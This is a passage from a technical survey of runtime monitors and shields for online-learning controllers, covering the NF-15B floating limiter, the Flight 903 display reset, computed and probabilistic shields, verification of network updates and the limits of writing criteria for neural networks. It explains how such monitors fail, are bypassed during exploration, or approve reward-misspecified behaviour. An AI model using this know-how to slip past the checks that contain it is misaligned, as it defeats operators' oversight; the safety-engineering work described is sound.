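| Pitch rate | ±45°/s | ±60°/s |
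| Roll rate | ±75°/s | ±300°/s |
| Normal (vertical) acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Lateral (sideways) acceleration | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 ft | 15,000 to 35,000 ft |

As written criteria these are hard to fault, since a single instrument reading can prove a violation.

Larson and colleagues then simulated a hardover that pitched the nose up. The monitor tripped at 6 g, which matches the 5 g entry if the table counts from the 1 g of level flight. The monitor was right to trip, and the fallback replaced the network as planned. But the aircraft was already rotating, and its momentum still carried it to about 10.5 g, which the pilot would have experienced too.

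Lowering the threshold would not have solved this. The pilots' requirement allows a peak of about 3 g from level flight. With the same 4.5 g of overshoot, the monitor would have had to trip at −1.5 g, so it would have been tripped permanently. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because an earlier trip would leave less rotation to overcome. But the test programme included deliberate 4 g turns, and any threshold below 4 g would have ended all of them, because an accelerometer reading of 3 g is the same whether the aircraft is settling into a 4 g turn or on its way to 10 g.

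In a simulated hardover in roll, the monitor never tripped because the lateral acceleration never reached its limit. Larson and colleagues still judged the response unacceptable. The wide setting allows such a case, since a sideways jolt of 0.8 g violates the pilots' requirement but stays within the table's limit.

### The floating limiter

The replacement watched the network's commands, which change before the aircraft does. It worked separately on roll, pitch and yaw, in the following steps.

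1. When the pilot engages the network, the limiter places a window around the current command, with an upper and a lower edge.
2. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can follow. The window keeps trying to centre itself on the command, but it can move only at a slow, fixed drift rate.
3. If the command keeps going in one direction faster than the window drifts, it reaches the edge. The limiter then passes on the value at the edge in place of the command.
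4. At that moment a persistence counter starts, and the limiter signals the network to stop learning.
5. If the command is still pressing against the edge when the counter runs out, the flight computer returns to the conventional control laws. It does so immediately if the command leaves a fixed outer range.

The floating limiter is a shield because it alters a command before the control surfaces act on it. The signal in the fourth step is especially important for an online learner. While the limiter holds the command back, the aircraft responds less than it would to the network's full output, so the error remains. Without the signal, the learning rule would respond to that error by pushing the weights still further.

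The network's commands are angular accelerations, in degrees per second squared. For pitch, with the stabilator frozen at its trim position (the one that holds the aircraft steady), the window setting was 52, the outer range was 300, and the counter ran for 0.10 seconds. Once the failure had settled, the window could drift by 90 units per second. Suppose the upper edge is 52 units above the current command and a fault makes the command jump by 200. The limiter lets through 52 units, and the edge rises by at most 9 more before the counter runs out, so the control surfaces receive at most about 61 of the 200 units.

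A damaged aircraft may also need a large correction so that its remaining control surfaces can hold it level. At the same drift rate, the network could build up a correction of 200 units over two or three seconds without reaching the limit. The limiter therefore allows a large correction that builds slowly but stops a smaller, sudden one.

In the simulated hardovers that the table had failed to handle, the floating limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g. Larson and colleagues also combined a hardover with a canard failure. Without the limiter, the aircraft reached 11 g and the load on the forward fuselage rose to more than twice the design limit. With the limiter, the peak was about 2.5 g.

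### Setting the constants

A tight window stops a runaway command early, but it also stops some commands that a damaged aircraft needs. Before a failure the network has little to do, so the window can be tight. Just after a failure the window needs to be wider so that the network can respond, and the right width may change again once the aircraft has settled. The engineers therefore gave the limiter three sets of constants, with three seconds for the transition.

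They tuned these constants in the simulator to meet the pilots' two acceleration limits and a structural rule that a hardover must not load any part of the airframe beyond 80% of its design limit. The remaining 20% was a margin for errors in the model of structural loads and for uncertainty about the adaptive controller. To check that loads stayed within the 80% limit, the team simulated rolls, 4 g turns and rolling reversals. Each run inserted a hardover at a different half-second of the manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs.

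If any run exceeded 80%, the team did not fly that test condition unless further analysis showed that the scripted stick movements had contributed. They then repeated the simulation with stick movements recorded from a pilot, and flew the condition if the loads stayed within the limit. This is reasonable because a pilot, unlike a script, reacts to the aircraft, but it made the safety argument depend partly on the pilot's skill.

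The limiter also raised false alarms. In a few simulated cases, usually those with the largest failures, it disengaged the network during a manoeuvre or within a few cycles of engagement. The pitch limit was usually the cause. The team again used recorded pilot inputs to get past the problem. In flight, Bomben and colleagues found no false alarms with normal piloting, though aggressive flying set the limiter off a few times. Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS* that very aggressive pilot inputs caused the project's only in-flight safety disengagements. According to Larson and colleagues, the pilot must not pull the stick back faster than the window drifts. They considered this a reasonable compromise because normal manoeuvres such as steadily tightening turns remained possible. It could be a serious restriction in a fighter under attack or an airliner avoiding a collision.

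The structural load itself would have been a more direct criterion. The team first tried to monitor it on board with its loads model, which predicted 45 loads at 20 places on the airframe, but the model needed more memory than the flight processor had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough anyway. The engineers kept adjusting the model's limits after comparing its predictions with measured loads, and on board each adjustment would have meant changing and retesting flight software. They instead calculated the loads on the ground and flew a simpler rule tuned to satisfy those calculations.

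That simpler rule required detailed knowledge of the failure, because the drift rates varied with the axis and with the type and size of the damage. In pitch, the final rate was 90 units per second for a stabilator frozen at trim and only 1 for one group of canard failures. The flight computers had injected the failures, so they could use the matching constants. After real damage, a person or system would first have to diagnose the failure. Bomben and colleagues write that the amount of tuning the control system as a whole needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

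### What the flights showed

The learning helped most when the aircraft was unstable. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured the phase margin, which is how much additional lag the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. A canard multiplier of 1 corresponds to the normal aircraft, and more negative values make it less stable.

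| Canard multiplier | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

The weights stayed bounded but did not always settle. With the multiplier at −1.5, the pilot twice performed a frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed. The weights kept changing during the second sweep, and one reached its cap. As a result, the aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the controller also reacted more strongly, which reduced the stability margin at high frequencies and could eventually have excited vibrations in the structure. The system did not measure its stability margin in flight, so neither the network nor a monitor could respond to a shrinking margin before oscillations began.

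The frozen stabilator gave worse results. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings better than 4 count as Level 1, the top band, and a 7 falls in Level 3, the bottom one. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report these ratings for holding a precise position:

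| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 laterally |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 laterally |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 laterally |

Both pilots rated the undamaged aircraft 2. Two pilots are too few for firm conclusions, and they were also learning. With the network off, Pilot A's rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between flights, and the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll.

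Pilot B's two 7s came from a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and amplify it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced it largely to a single learned weight, which fed roll signals into the pitch control. When they set that weight to zero in a model of the aircraft, the roll response looked normal again. A larger value for one of the roll weights would also have corrected it, but the network never learned that value because the roll errors stayed smaller than the dead zone, even during the oscillation, and the learning rule did not respond to them.

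The floating limiter was unsuited to this problem. It disengages the network when a command pushes in one direction for too long, but an oscillating command keeps reversing and can stay inside the limiter's window indefinitely. The network could therefore make the aircraft harder to fly while staying within every limit the engineers had written.

Burken and colleagues revised the network to improve its performance. They removed an input that was too closely related to the learning signal and had encouraged weights to grow in one direction. They also replaced the separate dead zones with one for each axis, slowed the learning during large manoeuvres, and made the weights decay slightly at every update. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the average rating for precise formation flying improved to 3 with the revised network, from 4 without a network and 5 with the original. In side-to-side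 rolling manoeuvres, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 degrees per second without a network to 7 with the revised one. These gains came from changing how the network learned, not from the limiter, which was there to contain the damage if the network went wrong.

### Flight 903 and the price of a false alarm

Any threshold involves a trade-off between late detection and false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm each would do. On the NF-15B, a false alarm ended a test run and gave the pilot a familiar controller. But the response to a false alarm can be worse than doing nothing, as on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, when it blanked the displays during an upset.

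An Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami was levelling off at 16,000 feet when its speed fell to about 170 knots. According to *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the automatic throttle had disengaged, but both pilots believed it was holding 210 knots. The stall warning sounded, and the aircraft rolled steeply to both sides and lost more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured.

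The roll rate exceeded 40 degrees per second, the limit in the displays' plausibility check, and this triggered the reset and a self-test. The captain said that white diagonal lines replaced the displays for two to three seconds, leaving only the standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

The probable cause of the upset in the NTSB (1997) accident record is the crew's failure to maintain airspeed, followed by poor stall recovery, but the check removed information that the crew needed to recover. The check had probably looked like a good rule for years, because an airliner almost never rolls fast enough to produce a reading above 40, so such a reading would usually have meant a faulty sensor. Airbus told the investigators that it knew of no earlier reset during an upset. A limit based on what is normal can have a very low false-alarm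 rate overall and still be wrong in most of the emergencies where it matters.

The floating limiter also sometimes rejected a genuine command. It was still worth using, largely because the engineers understood the physics and the fallback. They could simulate a runaway command at every half-second of a manoeuvre and calculate the loads on the airframe. Larson and colleagues found that the simulations matched the flight data closely in most respects, although Bomben and colleagues found that the canard failures were milder in the air than the simulator had predicted. The engineers also knew how the conventional controller behaved, and disengaging the network returned the pilot to what Bomben and colleagues call the baseline aircraft, presumably with a working stabilator. If the stabilator had really jammed, disengaging the network would have left the conventional controller to fly a damaged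 aircraft, which is the situation the network was meant to improve.

After Flight 903, the NTSB asked for new display software that would not reset during an upset, and for pilots to be taught that their screens might go blank. Training is the easier remedy, because the software has to distinguish a violent roll from a faulty sensor. It can't do that from the roll rate alone, so it needs a second source of evidence, such as an independent sensor to compare with the first.

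## Can the learning itself be kept within limits?

Engineers can check either an online learner's actions or the updates to its weights. A check on actions sits between the learner's command and the machine, as the floating limiter did on the NF-15B. A check on updates keeps the training algorithm's new weights out of the controller until they have passed.

### Handing over at the edge of a safe region

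The computer scientist Lui Sha built the Simplex architecture around the fallback controller. Engineers first work out the recoverable region, which is the set of all states from which the fallback could take over and keep the machine within its limits. The learner controls the machine freely inside that region, and the decision module switches to the fallback before the machine can leave it.

By the earlier calculation, the warehouse robot's fallback must start braking 6 m from a stationary person when the robot is travelling at 4 m/s. But the decision module takes a reading every tenth of a second, and the learner might accelerate between readings. If the motors can add 2 m/s², the robot could travel 0.41 m and reach 4.2 m/s before the next reading. Slowing to 2 m/s from that speed takes another 3.41 m, so the switch has to happen at 6.82 m. The extra 0.82 m depends on the motors and the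 sampling rate, not on what the network has learned.

After a switch, the fallback stays in control until the decision module hands control back, whereas a shield replaces a single action and lets the learner choose again at the next step. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) names Simplex as one of the ideas behind shielding.

### Computing a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically from a safety property in temporal logic and an abstraction of the environment. The abstraction is a coarse model with finitely many states that lists what might happen after each action. It needs no probabilities or rewards, but it must include everything the real environment can do that is relevant to the safety property.

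The procedure combines the abstraction and the rule into a safety game. One player, the environment, picks what happens next from the possibilities the abstraction allows. The other player picks the actions and loses if the play breaks the rule. An algorithm finds the winning region, the states from which the second player can avoid losing whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region.

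A corner of the warehouse with eight cells is small enough to do by hand:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | floor | belt | belt | chute |
| B | floor | floor | floor | floor |

The robot can wait or move one cell north, south, east or west, and a move into an outer wall leaves it where it is. It must never enter the chute. A conveyor belt runs east through A2 and A3. At A2 the robot may manage to drive off the belt, or the belt may carry it to A3. At A3 the belt is faster, and the robot ends up in the chute whatever it does.

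The calculation starts with $W_0$, the seven cells that do not themselves break the rule. It then keeps only the cells where at least one action is certain to stay inside the set, and repeats:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\,g \in W_k : \exists a \text{ such that every outcome of } a \text{ from } g \text{ lies in } W_k\,\}$$

The first round removes A3. The second removes A2, because every attempt to leave it may end at A3. The third removes nothing, so the winning region is A1 and all of row B. The shield blocks four moves (east from A1, and north from B2, B3 and B4) and permits the other 21 combinations of cell and action. A monitor that checked only the next cell would have let the robot drive from A1 onto the belt at A2, because being there breaks no rule.

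The same calculation can produce limits that nobody wrote down. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

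Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on learners, including a neural network that steered a simulated car clockwise around a block. The scene was 480 pixels square, and the car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car never crashed with the shield and learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing at the end of training. Such a crude shield was enough because the car's tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, well within the 60-pixel margin.

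### How blocked actions change what the learner learns

A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions before each choice. The learner then faces an ordinary learning problem with fewer actions, and the usual convergence proofs still apply if the learner can observe both the shield's state and the environment's.

A shield can also act after the learner has chosen, which works even with a learner that was never designed for shielding. But then the training algorithm needs a rule for handling the rejected action. Suppose the robot at A1 proposes east, the shield substitutes south, and the robot earns a reward for getting closer to the packing station. If the algorithm credits that reward to "east", the robot will go on proposing east. If it punishes "east" instead, the robot may learn to avoid it, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. Either way, the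 shield has to stay on after training. If an operator removed it because the robot had been behaving well, the robot might drive onto the belt.

Punishment also worsened the results in one grid world, where the robot had to avoid a moving opponent. The only version that found the best path received no punishments. It ranked three actions at each step, and the shield took the highest-ranked safe one.

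A shield that is still improving may let a dangerous but rewarding action through early in training, and the learner may then get stuck proposing that action after the shield has begun to block it. Goodall and Belardinelli solve this by assigning every rejected action a value of zero. Their theory assumes that real rewards are never negative, so a blocked action cannot look better than a permitted one.

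### Allowing some risk

If a stack of pallets fills B1, the only way out of A1 is over the belt, so the shield keeps the robot at A1 permanently. If the robot fails to cross the belt safely only once in ten thousand attempts, the warehouse's operators might prefer to accept that risk. Probabilistic shields allow this by replacing the absolute ban on violations with a limit on their probability.

Such a limit can be impossible to enforce without also ruling out acceptable policies. Suppose the warehouse allows a 5% chance of a collision per trip, and the dispatcher sends the robot to the north or south aisle with equal probability. Each aisle has a shortcut with a 10% chance of a collision. Taking the shortcut in only one aisle gives an overall risk of 5%, while taking it in both gives 10%. When the robot is in the north aisle, the shield has no evidence of what it would have done in the south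 one. If the shield permits both shortcuts, a learner can exceed the limit, but if it blocks either, it rules out an acceptable policy.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that this difficulty is general. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment in which actions have random outcomes.) For any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can make every policy safe while leaving every already safe policy unchanged. With a limit of zero, a shield can do both.

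The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, gets more information by requiring the learner, when it chooses each action, to divide its remaining risk budget in advance among the possible next states. The robot could assign 10% to the north aisle and nothing to the south, which averages 5%. If it then arrives in the south aisle, its budget is zero and the shield blocks the shortcut.

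### When nobody has a model of the environment

Besides the rule, someone has to give the shield a model of the environment, choose how far ahead it looks, and provide a fallback that is safe to use in every state the shield lets the learner reach.

In a simulated world, the model may take almost no work to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates it from a grid world with a single command, which is possible because the grid world is a program. For a real warehouse, engineers have to estimate the model from data.

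Suppose they test the belt at A2 twenty times and the robot drives off every time. The simplest estimate of the failure rate is zero, and a shield using that estimate would let the robot onto the belt. But a robot that fails 10% of the time would still succeed twenty times in a row about one time in eight. The 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to 16.8%. After 200 successes and no failures, the upper limit is 1.8%. If the permitted risk is 5%, a shield that uses the upper limit would keep the robot off the belt after 20 tests and let it on after 200.

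Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built shields from such intervals and compared them with shields based on simple estimates, using two versions of each of three simulated environments. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With small and moderate samples, the shields based on simple estimates often missed the required safety level while earning high rewards. The interval shields met it but earned lower rewards when data were scarce. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples were not enough to build an interval shield.

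The experiments measured safety over only 15 episodes per evaluation and three training runs, too few to confirm directly that the risk is small, so the case for these shields depends mainly on the proof. The proof assumes that the samples come from the environment in which the learner will work. In the experiments, the samples came from a simulator, where falling down a chute does no damage.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tried having the learner gather the data while it works. Their shield starts with a list of possible transitions but no probabilities, and they recompute it every 1,000 episodes from the learner's experience. A cautious shield blocks untried actions because it can't distinguish them from dangerous ones, so the missing data are never collected. They therefore let the learner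 bypass the shield to explore, choosing at random from all actions on 5% of its steps. This helped the learner find better routes in two of their five environments, but the shield doesn't cover those exploratory steps during training.

A model can also be wrong from the start or become wrong later. If maintenance staff extend the belt to A1 and nobody updates the abstraction, the shield will permit waiting at A1, and the belt will carry the robot to A2, a move the abstraction rules out. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction, so any mismatch counts as a win for the shield, and it permits every action from then on. A second monitor should therefore compare the trace with the abstraction and raise an alarm at the first mismatch. Rushby recommends this kind of assumption monitor, and it needs no new criterion because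 the abstraction already is one.

### Look-ahead and fallback

In the warehouse corner, the chute is three steps from A1, so a shield that looked only two steps ahead would let the robot onto the belt. Brorholt and colleagues measured the effect of look-ahead over 100 repetitions of each set-up. In their crossroads environment, the learner picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a risk that appears late. In their gravity environment, the learner has to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in.

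| Look-ahead (steps) | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a look-ahead of 75 steps was no better than one of 6. In the gravity environment, each increase made the system somewhat safer but reduced its reward somewhat. An engineer who doesn't know how late the danger can appear has no principled way to choose how far to look ahead.

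The fallback raises a similar difficulty. It is trivial in the warehouse corner, where the robot can wait on any floor cell, but in harder environments someone has to build it. Goodall and Belardinelli's system learns it, training two policies at once, one for the task and a backup whose only goal is to avoid violations. The shield permits a task action if the backup could take over afterwards with an acceptably small risk. They prove that the total risk stays within the limit for any task policy, which is the guarantee an online learner needs. The proof requires that the backup be safe enough from every starting state and that the shield estimate the backup's risk correctly.

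How soon that guarantee applies depends on prior knowledge. If engineers know the transition probabilities, it holds from the first step of training. If the system estimates them, it holds with high probability once the learner has tried every action in every state often enough. If the system learns only a risk estimate and no model, the proof covers only the policy it eventually converges to, not early training. *ProSh* (2025) also works without a model, and its guarantee likewise depends on how accurately its learned backup critic estimates risk.

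Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with ProbShield, an earlier method that also has formal guarantees, in environments with known probabilities. In a small Pacman game with a required safety level of 99%, their shield reached 99.7% with a return of 0.995, and ProbShield reached 99.3% with a return of 0.966. In a grid world with bombs, their shield's return was 26.3 and ProbShield's was 19.0. They also applied their method to the submarine game Seaquest, with the rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield estimated risk with a learned neural model, and violations became rare but did not stop. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues had prevented every violation of their own two Seaquest rules, but their shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator.

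A safe fallback may still perform poorly. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that shields commonly substitute a random safe action or follow a fixed controller, without accounting for the effect on later performance. Their shield simulates several safe continuations and selects the more promising ones. They tested it only in grid worlds.

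### Checking every update before it acts

A shield needs an action to block, but some learned components only supply information, such as a network that predicts where a pedestrian will walk next and keeps adapting to the people it sees. Engineers can check these components themselves after each update.

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, state the requirement as

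$$f^t(\mathcal{X}(t)) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}(t)$$

Here $f^t$ is the network at time $t$, $\mathcal{X}(t)$ is the set of inputs it might currently receive, and $\mathcal{Y}(t)$ is the set of permitted outputs. The network may be used only if it maps every input in $\mathcal{X}(t)$ to an output in $\mathcal{Y}(t)$. Proving this covers infinitely many inputs, but it is a much smaller task than a proof before deployment, which would have to cover every input set and every future version of the network.

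The proof works by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. In an example from Wei and Liu, the input lies between −5 and 3, and the output must lie between −2 and 12. The first calculation gives an output range of 0 to 13, which exceeds the upper limit. Range arithmetic overestimates the output range, so this result does not show a violation. Splitting the input range at −1 gives output ranges of 2 to 10 and 0 to 5, both within the limits.

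Larger networks need many splits, and repeating them after every update is slow. Wei and Liu reuse the previous splits. They also replace each weight by a small interval, so the proof still holds after any update that keeps every weight within its interval. If a weight is 2, for example, they verify the network for every value from 1.9 to 2.1, and an update that moves the weight to 2.05 needs no new proof.

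Their main test was a network that predicts three future velocities of a moving person from three past ones. It had four layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and it learned over 100 time steps. They also tested an image classifier. The average times per check were:

| Network | Weights that change | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion prediction | all | 11.55 s | 0.434 s |
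| Motion prediction | last layer only | 11.40 s | 0.121 s |
| Image classifier | all | 74.8 s | 7.8 s |

These are speed-ups of roughly 27, 94 and 10 times. Whether they are enough depends on how often the system learns. A check of 0.434 seconds is fast enough for a robot that updates after each trip, but too slow to follow every update of the NF-15B's network, which changed its weights every 12.5 milliseconds. The method also saves less time when the weights change quickly, because they leave their intervals sooner.

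The checks were also incomplete. In the motion test with all weights changing, the verified regions covered about 93% of sampled inputs, with or without the shortcuts. The remaining 7% were unproved rather than wrong, but the requirement as written allows no exceptions. The property only required predicted speeds and accelerations to stay within a plausible range, so a prediction could satisfy it and still point in the wrong direction. For images, even the set of inputs is hard to define.

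When a check fails, Wei and Liu would stop the network and repair it, but they leave the repair to future work. An online learner can more simply keep using the last weights that passed. This works only if the permitted outputs and the range of inputs are still the same. If the inputs have changed, the old weights may fail too.

### Repairing a controller and its certificate

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, take up repair, for controllers that come with a certificate. A certificate is a function whose properties, if they hold everywhere, prove that the controller is safe. The type used for safety is a barrier function $B$, which gives every state a number and must meet three conditions:

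- $B \ge 0$ in every starting state.
- $B < 0$ in every unsafe state.
- $\dot{B} + B \ge 0$ wherever $B \ge 0$, so $B$ can sink towards zero but never cross it.

For the warehouse robot at speeds above 2 m/s, with the person standing still, the earlier braking condition becomes a barrier function when written as a difference:

$$B = (d - 3) - \frac{v^2 - 4}{4}$$

While the robot brakes at 2 m/s², the first part of $B$ shrinks at the rate $v$ and the second part offsets this, so $B$ stays constant and the third condition holds. $B$ turns negative as soon as a violation becomes unavoidable, so monitoring both the certificate and the rule gives earlier warning than monitoring the rule alone.

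Nobody can derive $B$ by hand for a drone among many others. Existing methods train two neural networks together, one as the controller and one as the barrier function, but training doesn't ensure that the conditions hold everywhere. Yu and colleagues run the system, record each state where the rule or a condition fails, and retrain both networks on those states.

They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Monitoring 1,000 runs and then retraining raised the share of time the drone spent clear of the unsafe region from 93.99% to 99.13%. When they monitored only the rule and not the certificate, the share rose to 96.61%. In a two-minute run, the drone would therefore spend about seven seconds in the unsafe region before retraining, one second after it, and four seconds after retraining with the rule alone.

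The repaired certificate was still not a proof. The third condition held about 91% of the time, up from 45%, and Yu and colleagues say their method guarantees nothing about the repaired controller. It could even be worse than the original, though they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time. Because the repair learns from violations, it is better suited to a simulator than to real roads. Training can alter every part of the arrangement except the list of unsafe states, which a person still has to write.

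### Watching the training process

A monitor can also track the progress of learning, without judging actions or outputs. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho designed three such monitors, including the one described earlier that checks whether a learner has seen enough of its environment. It estimates the error in the learner's value function, which predicts future reward. In the police-patrol example, it reports "satisfied" once the estimated bias is below 5% of the value and the standard deviation is below 2% in all 18 combinations of hour and place.

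Another monitor estimates how close the current policy is to the best one by computing upper and lower bounds on the ratio of the current policy's value to the best policy's. In the example, the upper bound must be at least 70% and the lower bound at least 50%.

The remaining monitor predicts how long the learner will need to evaluate a policy after something changes. With the example's settings, each update shrinks the error to at most 0.625 of its previous size. The error starts at no more than 6 and has to fall below 0.05, which takes just over ten updates. The schedule updates each of the six nightly shifts once every six steps, so the monitor predicts 62 steps. In the simulation, the learner needed about 30.

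These monitors apply only to problems with finitely many states and actions, and the error estimates require the learner to have tried every action in every state at least once. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho leave deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network handles continuous quantities, to future work.

Even where the three monitors apply, they measure progress towards whatever reward the designers chose. The patrol scheduler earns between 0 and 3 points, depending on the severity of the crime that a patrol spots. It earns nothing when the sight of a patrol car deters a burglary. A scheduler that had learned this reward perfectly would send cars where they would witness serious crimes, and all three monitors could report success.

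A learner can also converge while still breaking a rule that its reward hardly reflects. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an unshielded agent in a grid world with lava converged to a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. At the crossroads, Brorholt and colleagues' unshielded learner received a penalty for every violation but still settled on the more rewarding road, where 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe.

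## Why are criteria hard to write for neural networks?

The warehouse rule mentions only a distance and a speed, but it is harder to write than it looked because $d$ is the distance to the nearest person. A laser scanner measures the distance to everything, including racks, pallets and other robots, so some component has to decide which of those shapes are people. On a robot like this one, that component would be a neural network working from camera images.

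The monitor inherits that network's mistakes. Suppose the network misses one person in a thousand and the robot meets 200 people a day. About once every five days, someone is within 3 m of the robot while the monitor's trace shows an empty aisle. If the speed controller relies on the same network, the robot won't slow down for that person and the monitor won't detect the failure.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give an example in which the gap is visible in the formula. A car must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. With $x$ for the light and $v$ for the car's speed, the requirement is

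$$\Box\,(x = \text{red} \rightarrow \Diamond^{[0,3]}\, v = 0)$$

The braking software never receives $x$. It receives the label that a network assigns to the camera image, so the formula it can satisfy is

$$\Box\,(\text{Class} = \text{red} \rightarrow \Diamond^{[0,3]}\, v = 0)$$

If the network labels a red light green, the car drives through the junction without breaking the second formula, the only one that a monitor reading the same label can check.

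A speed limit should mean the same thing whatever an online learner's weights are, but it does so only if $d$ comes from a component that doesn't learn. If the person detector keeps updating, each update slightly changes which shapes count as people, and therefore changes the rule.

### Four obstacles

**The concept may have no formal definition.** To a computer, a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a table of 1.8 million numbers between 0 and 255. A formula for "person" would have to be true of every table that shows a person and false of all others. It would have to cover people who are crouching, half hidden by a rack, or wearing a dark coat in a dark aisle. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) conclude in *CAMUS* that no exact characterisation of a pedestrian exists, and that writing one by hand would be laborious and the result still incomplete. They also point out that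 checking whether a network found every pedestrian in an image is circular, because the checker needs their locations, and a method that could read these from the image without error would already be a perfect detector.

Engineers choose neural networks when they lack a definition of the task. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the usual view that machine learning is for problems where people have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for turning the inputs into the outputs.

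**It may be impossible to describe the inputs a criterion applies to.** A criterion often requires a certain kind of output for a certain kind of input. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that reads a camera image and outputs the next point for the car to drive to. One requirement was that the network should never direct the car far left when the road bends strongly right. The limit on the output is simple to write, but nobody can write "the road bends strongly right" as constraints on pixels, so Cheng and colleagues had to train another network to recognise the bend.

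A criterion for a network that processes images needs a condition limiting which images it covers. Any table of 1.8 million pixel values is technically an image, and the number of possible tables has about 4.3 million digits. Almost all of these tables look like static. Cheng and colleagues found that a verification tool allowed to search all of them always finds a counterexample, but one so unlike anything a camera would record that experts reject it.

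**The correct answer may be unknown when the monitor checks a prediction.** Suppose a bank's network predicts whether an applicant will repay a five-year loan. "Repaid in full" is clearly defined, and the application form determines what counts as a valid input. But the bank may have to wait five years for the outcome, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If the network updates every night, it will have changed about 1,800 times by the end of the loan, so the outcome will show whether a version that no longer exists was right.

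**The goal may be open-ended or disputed.** New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* explains that explicit rules have never worked well for conversation because it is too unruly and depends too much on context. The same joke can be friendly between colleagues and cruel to a stranger. People can't define a person in pixels, but they almost always agree on whether a picture shows one, so their labels can stand in for a definition. Labels are a weaker substitute for a definition of offensive jokes, because people disagree about which jokes are offensive.

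### Similar inputs, same answer

Since researchers can't write down the right answer, they often require only that the answer be stable. Local robustness is the most common criterion of this kind. A network $C$ is robust around an input $x_0$ if

$$\|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; C(x) = C(x_0)$$

The distance is usually the largest change in any single pixel. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ means that no pixel may change by more than 5% of the range. The criterion grew out of the discovery that changes too small for people to see can alter a network's answer. It is completely explicit, and software can sometimes prove that a network meets it.

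However, the formula does not include the correct answer. A detector that answers "no person" to every image is perfectly robust. So is one that misses the worker behind the pallet and would also miss the same worker in slightly brighter light. This matters less before deployment, because engineers can choose a labelled $x_0$ and confirm that the network gets it right. At runtime there is no label, so a monitor that checks robustness around the current image can approve an answer that is robust but wrong.

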